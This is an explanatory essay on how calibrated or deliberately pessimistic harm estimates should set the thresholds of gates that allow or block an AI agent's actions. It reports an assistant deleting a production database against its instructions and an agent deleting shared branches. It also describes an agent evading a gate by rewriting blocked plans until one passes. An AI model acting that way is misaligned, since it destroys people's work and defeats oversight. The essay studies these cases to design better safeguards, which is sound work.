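# Calibrated or deliberately pessimistic: how harm estimates should decide what an AI agent may do

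## What does it mean for a probability estimate to decide what an agent may do?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. Given a task, it runs commands, edits files, queries databases or sends messages until the task is finished. Most of these actions are harmless, but some do damage that can't be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent incident in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data of a running service, although its instructions forbade this. One safeguard is a gate, which some papers call a guardrail. It allows or blocks each action the agent proposes before the action runs. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a gate was the default setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by August 2026.

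### The loop

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of a gate that uses a harm estimate to decide whether an agent's action may run. The agent proposes an action, and a separate predictor uses the proposal and its context to estimate the probability that the action causes harm. If this estimate is above a threshold fixed in advance, the gate blocks the action; otherwise the action runs.

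Many designs add a third outcome, in which the action waits for a person to decide. *DreamGuard* (2026) has the outcomes pass, hold and block. In *NEXUS* (2026), when a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, a risk score determines whether the system blocks it or asks the user. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the choice between acting and handing over to a human as depending on whether a probability crosses a threshold.

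Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example from the company's incident log that fits the loop well. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on code. Programmers keep some on their own machines and others on a shared server, where colleagues can reach them. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. But the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and one of the server branches may have contained a colleague's unfinished work.

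Harm here means that the deletion destroys work somebody still needs. Its probability depends on what the user meant, whether the branches hold anything that exists nowhere else, and whether the server keeps backups. Suppose the predictor returns 2% based on these factors. The deletion runs if the threshold is 5%, but if the threshold is 1%, the gate blocks it and the agent has to ask or find a less destructive way to do the job.

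All this assumes that blocking is the safe option. That is true for a branch deletion, since the worst result of blocking it is a cluttered server. It would be less obvious for an agent halfway through moving a database. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the assumption explicit in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their gate measures how much an action raises the odds of harm compared with withholding it, and an agent under such a gate needs a conservative default to fall back on. They note that the threshold needs a separate analysis where inaction carries its own risk.

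### Calibration

Some gates produce scores that look like probabilities but aren't. The gate in *SafeHarness* (2026) asks a language model to answer SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE and turns the answers into risk scores of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.85. A score of 0.15 doesn't mean that 15 of every 100 actions with that score are harmful. *CASEL* (2026) compares raw scores with actual outcomes on data set aside for the purpose, and uses the comparison to convert each score into a probability of failure. *NEXUS* similarly fits an S-shaped curve to its scores, which cut the average gap between estimate and observed frequency by a factor of about 6.5 on a synthetic benchmark.

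Such conversions are meant to produce calibrated estimates. A predictor is calibrated if a share p of the actions it rates at p turn out to be harmful. The table below shows the record of an invented predictor over 10,000 actions. It rated 1,000 of them at 2%, as it did the branch deletion, and 20 of those proved harmful. The harm rates in the other rows also match the estimates.

| Harm estimate | Actions | Harmful | Harmless |
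|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8,000 | 40 | 7,960 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |

Calibration is a property of groups of actions, so it guarantees nothing about this particular deletion. A predictor can even be calibrated without distinguishing harmful actions from safe ones. Suppose a second predictor ignores the proposed action and always returns 2%, the average rate of harm. Of the 10,000 actions, 200 are harmful, so this predictor is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless for a gate, because reading a file and wiping the team's branches get the same estimate, and any threshold either allows every action or blocks every action. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that a predictor that always gives the average rate meets the definition of calibration in any environment.

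The point is an old one in weather forecasting. *On Individual Risk* (2014) has a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains every other day. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, set this forecaster beside a rival who correctly says 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones. Both are calibrated. To tell them apart, Foster and Hart use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), which splits exactly into two parts:

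Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days given that forecast. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather within each group of days that share a forecast, so it is low when most days in each group had the same weather. Both gate predictors have a calibration score of zero. The refinement score is 0.0165 for the predictor in the table and 0.0196 for the one that always returns 2%. The difference looks small because harm is rare and both predictors are nearly right on thousands of harmless actions.

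A more informative measure is what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Applied to harm, it is how often a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. The predictor in the table scores about 85%, while the constant predictor scores 50%, no better than chance.

In real systems, the model that ranks harm best is not always the best calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They judge text rather than actions, but the same statistics apply. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, with an average score of 94.06 out of 100, against 92.66 for the team's own LLaDA-Guard. But the average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.1384, against 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard.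 With the cut-off fixed at a probability of 0.5, LLaDA-Guard did better, scoring 84.91 to Qwen3Guard's 82.75 on F1, a measure that combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of alarms that were right. A good ranking is less useful when someone sets the threshold as if badly calibrated probabilities were accurate.

Miscalibrated probabilities can be corrected. If it rained on only 40% of the days for which a forecaster said 70%, Foster and Hart's remedy is to replace every 70% with 40%. This fixes the calibration without changing how the forecasts sort the days. Relabelling cannot make the constant predictor distinguish a file read from a deletion, because it gives both the same number. The remedy also needs a record of outcomes, which is fortunately short for the worst kinds of harm.

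### Misses and false blocks

A gate can err by allowing a harmful action (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false block). The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Here is how moving the threshold affects both rates when the calibrated predictor from the table stays the same.

| Threshold | Misses | Miss rate | False blocks | False-block rate |
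|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 75% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60 | 30% | 860 | 8.8% |
| 1% | 40 | 20% | 1,840 | 18.8% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 9,800 | 100% |

Each step down the table reduces misses but adds more false blocks for each harm prevented. Going from 20% to 5% stops 90 more harmful actions and adds 810 false blocks, or nine for each harm prevented. Going from 5% to 1%, the step that stops the branch deletion, prevents 20 more harms and adds 980 false blocks, or 49 for each. The last step adds 199 for each. Because the predictor is calibrated, these ratios follow directly from its estimates. Among actions rated 2%, for example, harmless ones outnumber harmful ones by 98 to 2, or 49 to one. Whether preventing one branch deletion justifies 49 false blocks depends on how bad each is, and decision theory turns that comparison into a formula for the threshold.

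When harm is rare, most blocks are mistakes, even with a decent predictor and perfect calibration. With the threshold at 5%, the false-block rate is only 8.8%, but 860 of the 1,000 actions the gate blocks are harmless. Users see those blocks but not the 9,000 actions the gate allowed.

With a fixed predictor, a gate can miss fewer risky cases only by blocking more benign ones, but a better predictor can reduce both errors. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares several gates on AgentDojo, a test suite in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. A gate named Sentinel missed only about 5% of the risky cases but blocked 90% of the benign ones. Progent blocked 37% of the benign cases but missed 47% of the risky ones. The paper's own gate also blocked 37% of the benign cases and missed only 4% of the risky ones. The choice between Sentinel and Progent depends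 on which error matters more, but the paper's gate does at least as well as both on each error. Progent would need a better predictor to match it, because changing the threshold would not be enough.

### Three places for caution

Suppose the team that owns the server decides, after a scare, that its gate should be more cautious. That could mean any of three changes.

The team could multiply every harm estimate by five. The estimate for the branch deletion would then rise from 2% to 10%, and a gate with a 5% threshold would block the deletion. The new estimate is pessimistic because it is deliberately higher than the best guess. It is also no longer calibrated, since only 2 in 100 of the actions raised from 2% to 10% will prove harmful.

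The team could instead lower the threshold from 5% to 1% and leave the estimates unchanged. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, places a margin for error in the threshold, which is "chosen conservatively to account for estimation error". The predictor in their design should be calibrated, and its answers should not depend on their effects.

In the invented record, these two changes block the same 2,000 actions. But they differ for anyone who uses the estimate itself. For example, the person asked to approve the deletion sees either 2% or 10% on the screen, depending on which change the team made.

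The remaining option is to replace the best guess by an upper bound, the highest probability of harm that the evidence still leaves plausible. The bound depends on how much evidence there is. Simeone gives a formula for the distance within which the true frequencies lie, with a chosen level of confidence, after n comparable cases. With two possible outcomes, harm or no harm, and 95% confidence, it comes to

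r = √((2 ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n) ≈ 1.48 / √n

and the cautious number is the observed rate plus r. If 2% of comparable deletions went wrong in the past, the bound is 16.8% after 100 cases, 6.7% after 1,000 and 3.5% after 10,000. With the threshold at 5%, the gate blocks the deletion in the first two situations and allows it in the last, although the best guess is 2% throughout. Sharper formulas exist for rare events, but they shrink in the same way.

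Past cases are often too few or too unlike the present one to count, and then the bound has to come from rival explanations. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority. Acting on the committee's highest estimate of harm gives a guarantee, because the true probability cannot be higher. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, and the paper's bounds account for this.

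Suppose there are two theories about the branches. Under the first, they are abandoned and deleting them is harmless. Under the second, a release team still builds from them, and deleting them has a 40% chance of doing harm. If the evidence gives the second theory a weight of 5%, the best guess is 5% of 40%, or 2%, while the pessimistic bound is the full 40%. The server's access log might show which theory is right. If nobody has touched the branches in two years, the second theory loses its weight and the bound drops towards zero. If the release team used them yesterday, the best guess rises to 40%. In both cases the best guess and the bound converge, provided that the true theory was among those considered.

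Multiplying every estimate by five, or dividing the threshold by five, treats all actions with a best guess of 2% alike. An upper bound on the probability of harm also depends on the amount of evidence, so it is higher for an unusual deletion with no precedents than for a routine one with ten thousand, even if the best guess for both is 2%. A bound can therefore change which of two actions looks riskier, which a uniform margin cannot do. It can also block many actions while evidence is scarce.

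So one option is a predictor that gives its most accurate estimate, with all the caution built into the threshold. The other is a predictor that deliberately overestimates the probability of harm, either by a fixed margin or by using a bound that tightens with evidence. Either can reduce misses, but doing so causes more false blocks. The disagreement is over which prevents more harm for the same number of false blocks, and which works better when the predictor is wrong. The choice is easier to settle when the predictor is right.

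## If the estimate is right, should caution go into the threshold or the estimate?

Whether preventing one bad branch deletion justifies 49 false blocks depends on two quantities. Let b be the gain when a harmless action runs and L the loss when a harmful one runs, both measured against blocking, which counts as zero. An action with a harm estimate of p then has an average value of

(1 − p)b − pL

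and the gate should allow it when this is positive, which means when

p < b / (b + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose the estimated chance that a deletion destroys a colleague's work is 2%. If losing the work is 30 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is 1/31, or 3.2%, and the gate allows the deletion. If it is 60 times as bad, the threshold is 1/61, or 1.6%, and the gate blocks it. With b = 1 and L = 999, the threshold is 0.001, so only actions with less than one chance in a thousand of harm may run. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for any classifier whose two kinds of error are not equally bad.

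The invented record of 10,000 actions bears the formula out. The table counts 1 for each false block and L for each miss.

| Threshold | Misses | False blocks | Cost if L = 30 | Cost if L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 50 | 4,550 | 9,050 |
| 5% | 60 | 860 | 2,660 | 4,460 |
| 1% | 40 | 1,840 | 3,040 | 4,240 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

The threshold in the table with the lowest total loss is 5% when L is 30 and 1% when L is 60. These thresholds block the same actions as the formula's thresholds of 3.2% and 1.6%.

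L is hard to estimate, and for a deleted production database any number will be little more than a guess. But every threshold implies some value of L. A team that picks 5% because it sounds reasonable has in effect decided that a harm is 19 times as bad as a false block.

### Paying for caution twice

Suppose a team believes L = 999 and sets its threshold at 0.001. The predictor's designers, who are also worried about harm, multiply every estimate by ten. The team now allows an action only if ten times its true probability of harm is below 0.001, so the threshold on the true probability is 0.0001. That is the right threshold for L = 9,999, a value that nobody on the team believes or chose.

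Multiplying the estimates by k makes the gate act as if the loss L were k(b + L) − b. On the invented record, with L = 60 and accurate estimates, the best gate has a total loss of 4,240. If the predictor multiplies its estimates by five and the threshold stays at 1.6%, the estimate for even the safest group rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, so the gate blocks everything and the total loss is 9,800.

Something similar happened in the cleanup of American toxic-waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already built caution into its policy, which was that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above the agency's goal after a cleanup. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that the agency's guidance then distorted this policy by prescribing methods and exposure figures that did not match it.

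### The case for accurate estimates

The argument for keeping caution out of the estimate has five premises.

1. The probability of a harm and its cost are separate quantities.
2. If both are right, the threshold formula gives the lowest average cost, so changing the estimate cannot improve on it.
3. People with different stakes use the same estimate.
4. A margin in the threshold is easy to see and to change, while a margin in the estimate tends to disappear from view.
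5. Outcomes expose errors more readily in an accurate estimate than in a deliberately high one.

The conclusion is that the predictor should report its best estimate and the threshold should carry the caution.

The premise about loss follows from the derivation above only if the estimate is right and the aim is to minimize average loss. There are good reasons to doubt the estimate when harms are rare or new, and the results on risk-averse agents show that the aim is also open to question.

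Two users of the same predictor can have different stakes. A developer who works alone and has nightly backups might put L at 10, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. A release team might put it at 200, which gives a threshold of 0.5%. With an estimate of 2%, the developer's gate allows the branch deletion and the team's gate blocks it, as each would want. If the predictor adds caution and reports 10% instead, both gates block, and the developer loses a useful action because of a risk that only the team faces. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a main attraction of calibrated probabilities is that people can apply their own stakes, even when these differ from the ones the model's makers had in mind.

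The best-known evidence about hidden margins comes from regulation. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how American agencies assessed cancer risks from chemicals. The EPA estimated a "plausible upper bound", and the officials who set policy rarely saw the most likely figure or the range around it. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected some officials to notice the inflation and start discounting the figures. Some people wanted high estimates because they considered cancer an especially dreadful way to die. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that, if so, policy should give more weight to a death from cancer, which means a larger L in the formula, and leave the probability unchanged.

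Deliberate pessimism makes estimates harder to check against outcomes, but how much harder depends on how the margin is added. If a predictor rates 1,000 actions at 2%, about 20 should prove harmful, and a count of 5 or 50 would reveal a fault. If it deliberately rates them at 10%, counts of 5, 20 and 50 are all consistent with what its designers intended. A fixed, documented multiplier does little damage, since anyone can divide it out. A margin spread over dozens of small modelling choices is much harder to remove. Under either policy, there is no record of whether the actions the gate blocks would have done harm.

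### Where the two policies come apart

Defenders of pessimistic estimates can fairly reply that, for a single fixed threshold, raising every estimate by the same rule is equivalent to lowering the threshold, as with the factor of five in the invented record. This holds for any rule that preserves the order of the estimates. In theory, changing the training data can have the same effect. Elkan proved how far to thin out one class of examples so that an ordinary classifier makes the right decisions when one kind of error is worse than the other. A gate with a fixed threshold of 50% would act as if its threshold were 0.1% if its makers kept only one in every 999 harmless examples. But he argued that in practice this rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard methods produce, which is a reason to move the threshold instead.

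So if a team has one gate, one threshold and one multiplier, it can put the caution in either the threshold or the estimate, provided that it chooses the threshold and the multiplier together. The choice matters when stakes vary, as they did for the developer and the release team, or when some estimates are inflated more than others.

Upper bounds, by design, overstate some risks more than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of two substances, A and B, where A is twice as dangerous as B. If an agency overstates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If people would use A in place of B, as can happen with competing pesticides, banning B increases the harm.

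The same thing can happen to an agent with two ways of doing a job. Suppose the usual delete command has gone wrong in 4% of 10,000 past cases, and a newer archiving tool in 2% of 100. The formula given earlier puts the upper bound at 5.5% for the command and 16.8% for the tool, so a gate with a threshold of 6% allows the command and blocks the tool. The tool has a short record, but if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, its expected failure rate is about 3%, still below the command's 4%. The gate has therefore blocked the option that should destroy fewer branches.

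The EPA came close to such a mistake over leaded petrol. When it moved to cut lead in 1985, critics objected that refiners would add more benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated benzene's harm by extrapolating in a straight line from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million down to a few parts per billion. For lead, it counted only effects documented near current exposures, and it left women out of the heart disease estimate because the key study had found a significant result only in men. Comparing the two estimates was therefore misleading and could have blocked the lead rule. It did not, because even the inflated benzene estimate for service stations was under four cases a year, and cutting lead would probably reduce benzene emissions overall.

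The policies also differ when a harm estimate is a product of several probabilities, as it often is. For the branch deletion, the gate might multiply the probability that the user meant only local branches, the probability that a server branch then holds work that exists nowhere else, and the probability that no backup has it. A cautious designer might replace each with its 95th percentile, a value that the true figure has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The product is then far more cautious than a 95th percentile. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) analyzes this effect for independent lognormal factors, whose logarithms follow a bell curve.

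Suppose there are three such factors with equal spread. On the logarithmic scale, each 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the three add up to 4.935. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3, or about 1.732, times that of one factor, because independent errors partly cancel. The combined estimate therefore lies 4.935/1.732, or about 2.85, standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile. A designer who wanted a 1-in-20 chance of underestimating the risk has ended up with a chance of about 1 in 500.

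How much this matters depends on the spread. Suppose each of the three probabilities has a median of 20% and a 95th percentile of 60%.

| Quantity | Harm estimate |
|---|---|
| Product of the medians | 0.8% |
| Mean of the product | 1.6% |
| 95th percentile of the product | 5.4% |
| Product of the 95th percentiles | 21.6% |

A gate with a 10% threshold would allow the deletion on any of the first three figures and block it on the last. The product of the bounds is four times the bound the designer wanted. Cullen (1994) uses this ratio as one of two measures of compounding in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*; the other is the percentile that the product reaches. Cullen applied both measures to simple products and to five published risk simulations, and found that caution compounds dramatically in some cases and much less in others. In a simpler example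 from Nichols and Zeckhauser, five factors each set at twice their expected value give an estimate 32 times too high.

### The dispute over "plausible conservatism"

American regulators argued about this for years. *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a letter to the magazine that had published Nichols and Zeckhauser, denied the charge for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, stating that its assessments had relied on best estimates rather than upper bounds. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, published in Resources, reports that the EPA decided in September 1988 to rewrite its guidelines, and that proposed re-evaluations of chemicals such as arsenic and dioxin had generally lowered the risk figures by about a factor of 10.

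The fullest exchange is in two appendices to *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, a 1994 report by the US National Research Council. In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Adam Finkel proposed that when scientists disagree about which model is right, the EPA should use the one that gives the highest risk, as long as experts consider it plausible. Roger McClellan and Warner North replied in *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*.

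Finkel starts by observing that the two errors are not equally bad. A traveller who doesn't know whether the queue at the airport will take no time or 20 minutes will not plan for the average, because missing the plane is much worse than waiting for it. This is a weak argument for high estimates, because the traveller leaves early to avoid missing the plane, and the threshold formula already includes how bad that would be. McClellan and North use the same trip to argue that most travellers would rather know that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5% chance that the drive takes more than an hour.

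Finkel has a better argument about what "best estimate" means. When uncertainty about a risk is wide and skewed upward, the mean is far above the median. If the standard error is a factor of ten in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median, close to the 90th percentile, which is 19 times the median. Minimizing average loss requires the mean, so a "best estimate" that is really a median is much too low. Nichols and Zeckhauser also recommend the mean. In their example, a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 with 90% probability and 1 in 10,000 with 10% probability, so the mean is about 2 in 100,000, roughly double the most likely figure and a fifth of the upper bound. An accurate estimate for a gate therefore has to be the mean.

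The same mathematics limits when the complaint about compounding applies. If each estimate being multiplied has a standard error of a factor of 25 or more, its 95th percentile is about equal to its mean or below it, so multiplying several 95th percentiles adds little or no caution compared with multiplying the means. Spreads that wide are rare among everyday probabilities, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and a mean nearly 200 times the median therefore requires a median of about half a percent or less. Such spreads are more believable for very rare catastrophes.

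Finkel also objects to letting managers add the margin afterwards. He argues that managers who haven't looked at the alarming models cannot know what they are trying to be safe from, and that a standard safety factor would make some decisions far too cautious and others not cautious enough. This is a reason not to use a gate that receives only the 2% and applies the same margin to every estimate. It is not a reason to raise the 2%, because the predictor could report the alarming theory next to its estimate.

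That is close to what McClellan and North want. They accept cautious assumptions as a starting point where specific evidence is missing. But they object to keeping each assumption until its replacement is shown to be cautious enough as well as supported by evidence, because that discourages the research that could replace it. For formaldehyde at one part per million, the default method gave an upper bound on cancer risk of 1.6%. Measurements of how much of the chemical reached the tissue lowered that bound to 0.28% with data from rats, and then to 0.033% with data from monkeys. They also worry that if officials receive only one number built from cautious assumptions, whoever chose the assumptions has set the policy.

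Finkel concedes that caution can distort comparisons between risks. He proposes keeping the level of caution explicit and roughly constant, and using central estimates to rank risks. The committee could not agree on a principle and recommended none. It did agree that analysts should not report only the average when a risk is near zero under one theory and unacceptably high under another. The branch deletion was such a case, with two theories about the branches. A gate that acts alone can compare the average of 2% with its threshold, but a person asked to approve the deletion would do better to see both theories and check the access log.

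### How much calibration does a decision need?

Arguing for accurate estimates is of little use if the required accuracy can't be achieved. Full calibration is feasible for a single probability of harm, but it becomes much harder when the predictor has to distinguish many outcomes, such as lost data, leaked passwords and wasted money, because the number of examples needed to establish calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) propose a weaker standard, decision calibration, arguing that only errors that could change a decision matter.

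A predictor is decision calibrated for a set of users if each user's average loss, calculated from the predictions alone, equals the average loss they actually suffer. No user could then do better by adopting the decision rule of another user in the set. Each user also knows in advance how much harm to expect on average, which is useful when outcomes arrive late or never. If the users choose among a limited number of actions, the data required grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes.

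For a gate with one threshold, a slightly stronger version consists of two checks. The average harm estimate must equal the share of actions that prove harmful, both among the actions the gate allows and among those it would block. In the invented record with a threshold of 5%, the 9,000 allowed actions have an average estimate of 0.67%, and 60 of them are harmful. The 1,000 blocked actions have an average estimate of 14%, and 140 of them are harmful.

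Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, proved that if estimates pass these checks, taking them at face value is the best policy in the worst case. For a gate, the average loss depends only on the average rate of harm among allowed actions, so a gate that acts on its estimates at face value has the same expected loss in every world consistent with the checks. In one of those worlds, every estimate is exactly right, and no other policy does better there. No other policy can therefore have a better worst case, so adding a safety margin doesn't improve it. The result also holds for many users at once if the predictor passes the checks for each of them.

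However, a rule that is best in the worst case may not be best in other cases. Suppose the 8,000 actions rated 0.5% were all harmless and 60 of the 1,000 rated 2% were harmful. Both checks would still succeed, but the gate would allow a group with a 6% harm rate despite its 5% threshold. Someone who knew this would block that group. The theorem covers a gate whose operator knows only that the averages are right.

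When a predictor fails the checks but meets some weaker standard, the best worst-case policy is to act on an adjusted estimate. Planning for the worst case in this sense differs from assuming the most harm, because the adjustment can be downwards. If the operator knows only that the overall average of 2% is right, the policy ignores individual estimates and treats every action as a 2% risk. With a threshold of 5%, it would allow even an action rated at 50%. Kiyani and colleagues tested a less extreme adjustment on decisions about bike-sharing capacity and housing investment. When the test data resembled the training data, the adjustment reduced average utility from 0.474 to 0.463 for bikes and from 0.216 to 0.207 for housing. When the outcomes were the worst possible for someone who trusted the forecasts, it raised utility from 0.393 to 0.412 for bikes and from 0.155 to 0.166 for housing.

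### Agents that care about bad outcomes more than averages

All these results assume that the aim is the best average outcome, but some operators would rather have a result they can count on. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that picks a small risk level α, say 2%, and seeks the highest utility it can guarantee with probability at least 1 − α. The agent ignores its average utility and looks at a low quantile, known in finance as value at risk.

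For this agent, the most useful prediction is a set of outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The agent should choose the action whose worst result within the set is best. If the true outcome is in the set, the actual result will be at least as good as that worst result. The agent loses nothing by using a well-designed set instead of all the probabilities. Simeone proves this by taking the action with the best guaranteed utility and collecting every outcome in which it does at least that well. By definition, these outcomes have a total probability of at least 1 − α, so they form a valid set, and preparing for the worst of them gives the same guarantee. Conformal methods can build such sets from past data without knowing the true probabilities.

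Kiyani and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four responses: no action, antibiotics, quarantine or further tests. A policy that maximised average utility with a calibrated model took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. With α at 2%, the risk-averse policy cut this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

The threshold formula suggests that this result comes from the experiment's utility table rather than from a problem with trusting calibrated probabilities. In the table, testing a healthy patient scores 6 points less than leaving them alone, and leaving a COVID-19 patient alone scores 8 points less than testing them. If those are the only two conditions in question, b is 6 and L is 8, so the policy should take no action until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 6/14, or 43%. The calibrated policy followed the table. If missing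 a case is a critical mistake, L should be much larger than 8, which would also have led to more tests. The prediction set protects against missed cases without changes to the table, which helps when nobody trusts the table's numbers.

Hullman and colleagues point out that a set doesn't show how credible each outcome in it is, and that preparing for the worst may not suit a particular user. A doctor shown "healthy or COVID-19" can't tell whether COVID-19 has a 3% or a 60% probability.

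For a gate that can only allow or block, the risk-averse rule is also a threshold. If the probability of harm is at most α, the set can leave harm out and the gate allows the action. Otherwise the set includes harm and the gate blocks the action. The size of the loss doesn't affect the decision. With α at 1%, the gate would allow an action with a 0.5% chance of deleting the production database and block one with a 2% chance of deleting a scratch file. With L = 999, the averaging rule has a threshold of 0.1%, so it would block the action that risks the database. An operator whose main fear is a rare catastrophe gets more protection from an accurate probability and a large L than from a guarantee that holds 99% of the time.

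## When is a calibrated estimate still too low?

The case for reporting a best guess depends on the guess being right, and calibration is the usual test. It compares average estimates with average outcomes in a record of past actions. But a gate approves or blocks one action at a time, and the agent chooses which actions to propose. An estimate can therefore pass the test and still be far too low for the action at hand.

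### Dangerous groups inside a safe average

Suppose a predictor assigns a 0.6% chance of harm to each of 1,000 actions. Of these, 990 are routine, such as reading a file, and cause harm 0.1% of the time. The other ten are unusual, such as deleting branches on a shared server, and cause harm 50% of the time. The expected number of harmful actions is 990 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.99, or about 0.6% of the total. The predictor is calibrated, and a gate that blocks actions with estimates above 1% allows all 1,000.

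Suppose further training rewards the agent for tidying servers quickly, and it takes the unusual actions more often as a result. If it takes only those, it causes harm half the time, but every estimate is still 0.6%. If unusual actions grow only from 1% to 10% of the total, the harm rate still rises to 5.1%, more than eight times the estimate.

Multiplying the estimates by five doesn't help, because the predictor still lacks the information that routine and unusual actions differ. Both get 3%, so the gate blocks either all of them or none. An upper bound also fails if it treats all 1,000 actions as comparable cases. A separate upper bound for the ten unusual actions would make the gate block them, but so would a best guess of 50% for that group.

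*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stronger test, multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, and could include deletions, actions on shared servers and commands the agent has never used before. An algorithm looks within the groups for actions that share an estimate but whose outcomes don't match it, shifts their estimates, and repeats until no mismatch exceeds a chosen tolerance. The procedure can start from any predictor and leaves it at least as accurate overall.

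A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, would be enough for the 1,000 actions. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes it as requiring only that the average estimate in each group be close to the group's average outcome. The average estimate for the ten unusual actions would then have to rise to about 50%.

Both conditions protect only the groups in the collection. Protecting every possible subgroup would mean predicting every action perfectly, which is impossible from a small sample. Groups must also be recognisable in advance, which excludes "deletions that destroyed somebody's work". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, for a very rich collection, multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance whenever the collection contains a good one.

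The groups must also be fairly large. Estimating the harm rate of the unusual actions to within ten percentage points takes about 100 of them. If ten in every thousand actions are unusual, collecting those 100 takes about 10,000 actions, and about 50 of the 100 would do harm. For a group with no record, the best guess depends on which other actions the predictor treats as similar. A bound that widens when evidence is scarce is reasonable for such a group until somebody tries the action on a copy of the server.

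### Trying until something passes

An agent can also get past a good predictor by making many proposals. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to contain an error in the option's favour.

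*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes figures from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. With three options of equal true value, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With thirty options, the average shortfall is about two standard deviations. Real differences between the options reduce the shortfall, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart.

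Choosing the option with the best estimate is not necessarily a bad decision, as Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*. If thirty options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen. But a gate compares the estimate with a fixed threshold, so an estimate that is too favourable can lead it to allow an action it should block.

Suppose an agent can clean up the branches in many ways, each with a true harm probability of 3%. The predictor's errors are independent, follow a bell curve around zero and have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The agent rewrites its plan each time the gate blocks it. The table shows the chance that at least one version gets through.

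| Versions tried | Threshold 2% | Threshold 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% |

Halving the threshold or doubling every estimate makes the gate much safer against an agent that tries once, but makes little difference against one that tries a hundred times.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimate with Bayes' rule. In this setting, the raw estimate V should move towards the average m of such plans:

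posterior mean = m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the spread of the true probabilities and σ is the spread of the errors. If the plans average 3%, τ is half a percentage point and σ is one point, then w is 0.2. A raw estimate of 1% becomes 2.6%, and even a raw estimate of zero becomes 2.4%. A gate with a 2% threshold therefore blocks every version, even without a safety margin.

The correction works because a correct posterior mean stays accurate when plans are selected by their estimates. Plans with a posterior mean of 2.6% do harm 2.6% of the time, even after selection. Unbiased estimates average 3% across all plans whose true probability of harm is 3%, but that no longer holds for the plans that are selected.

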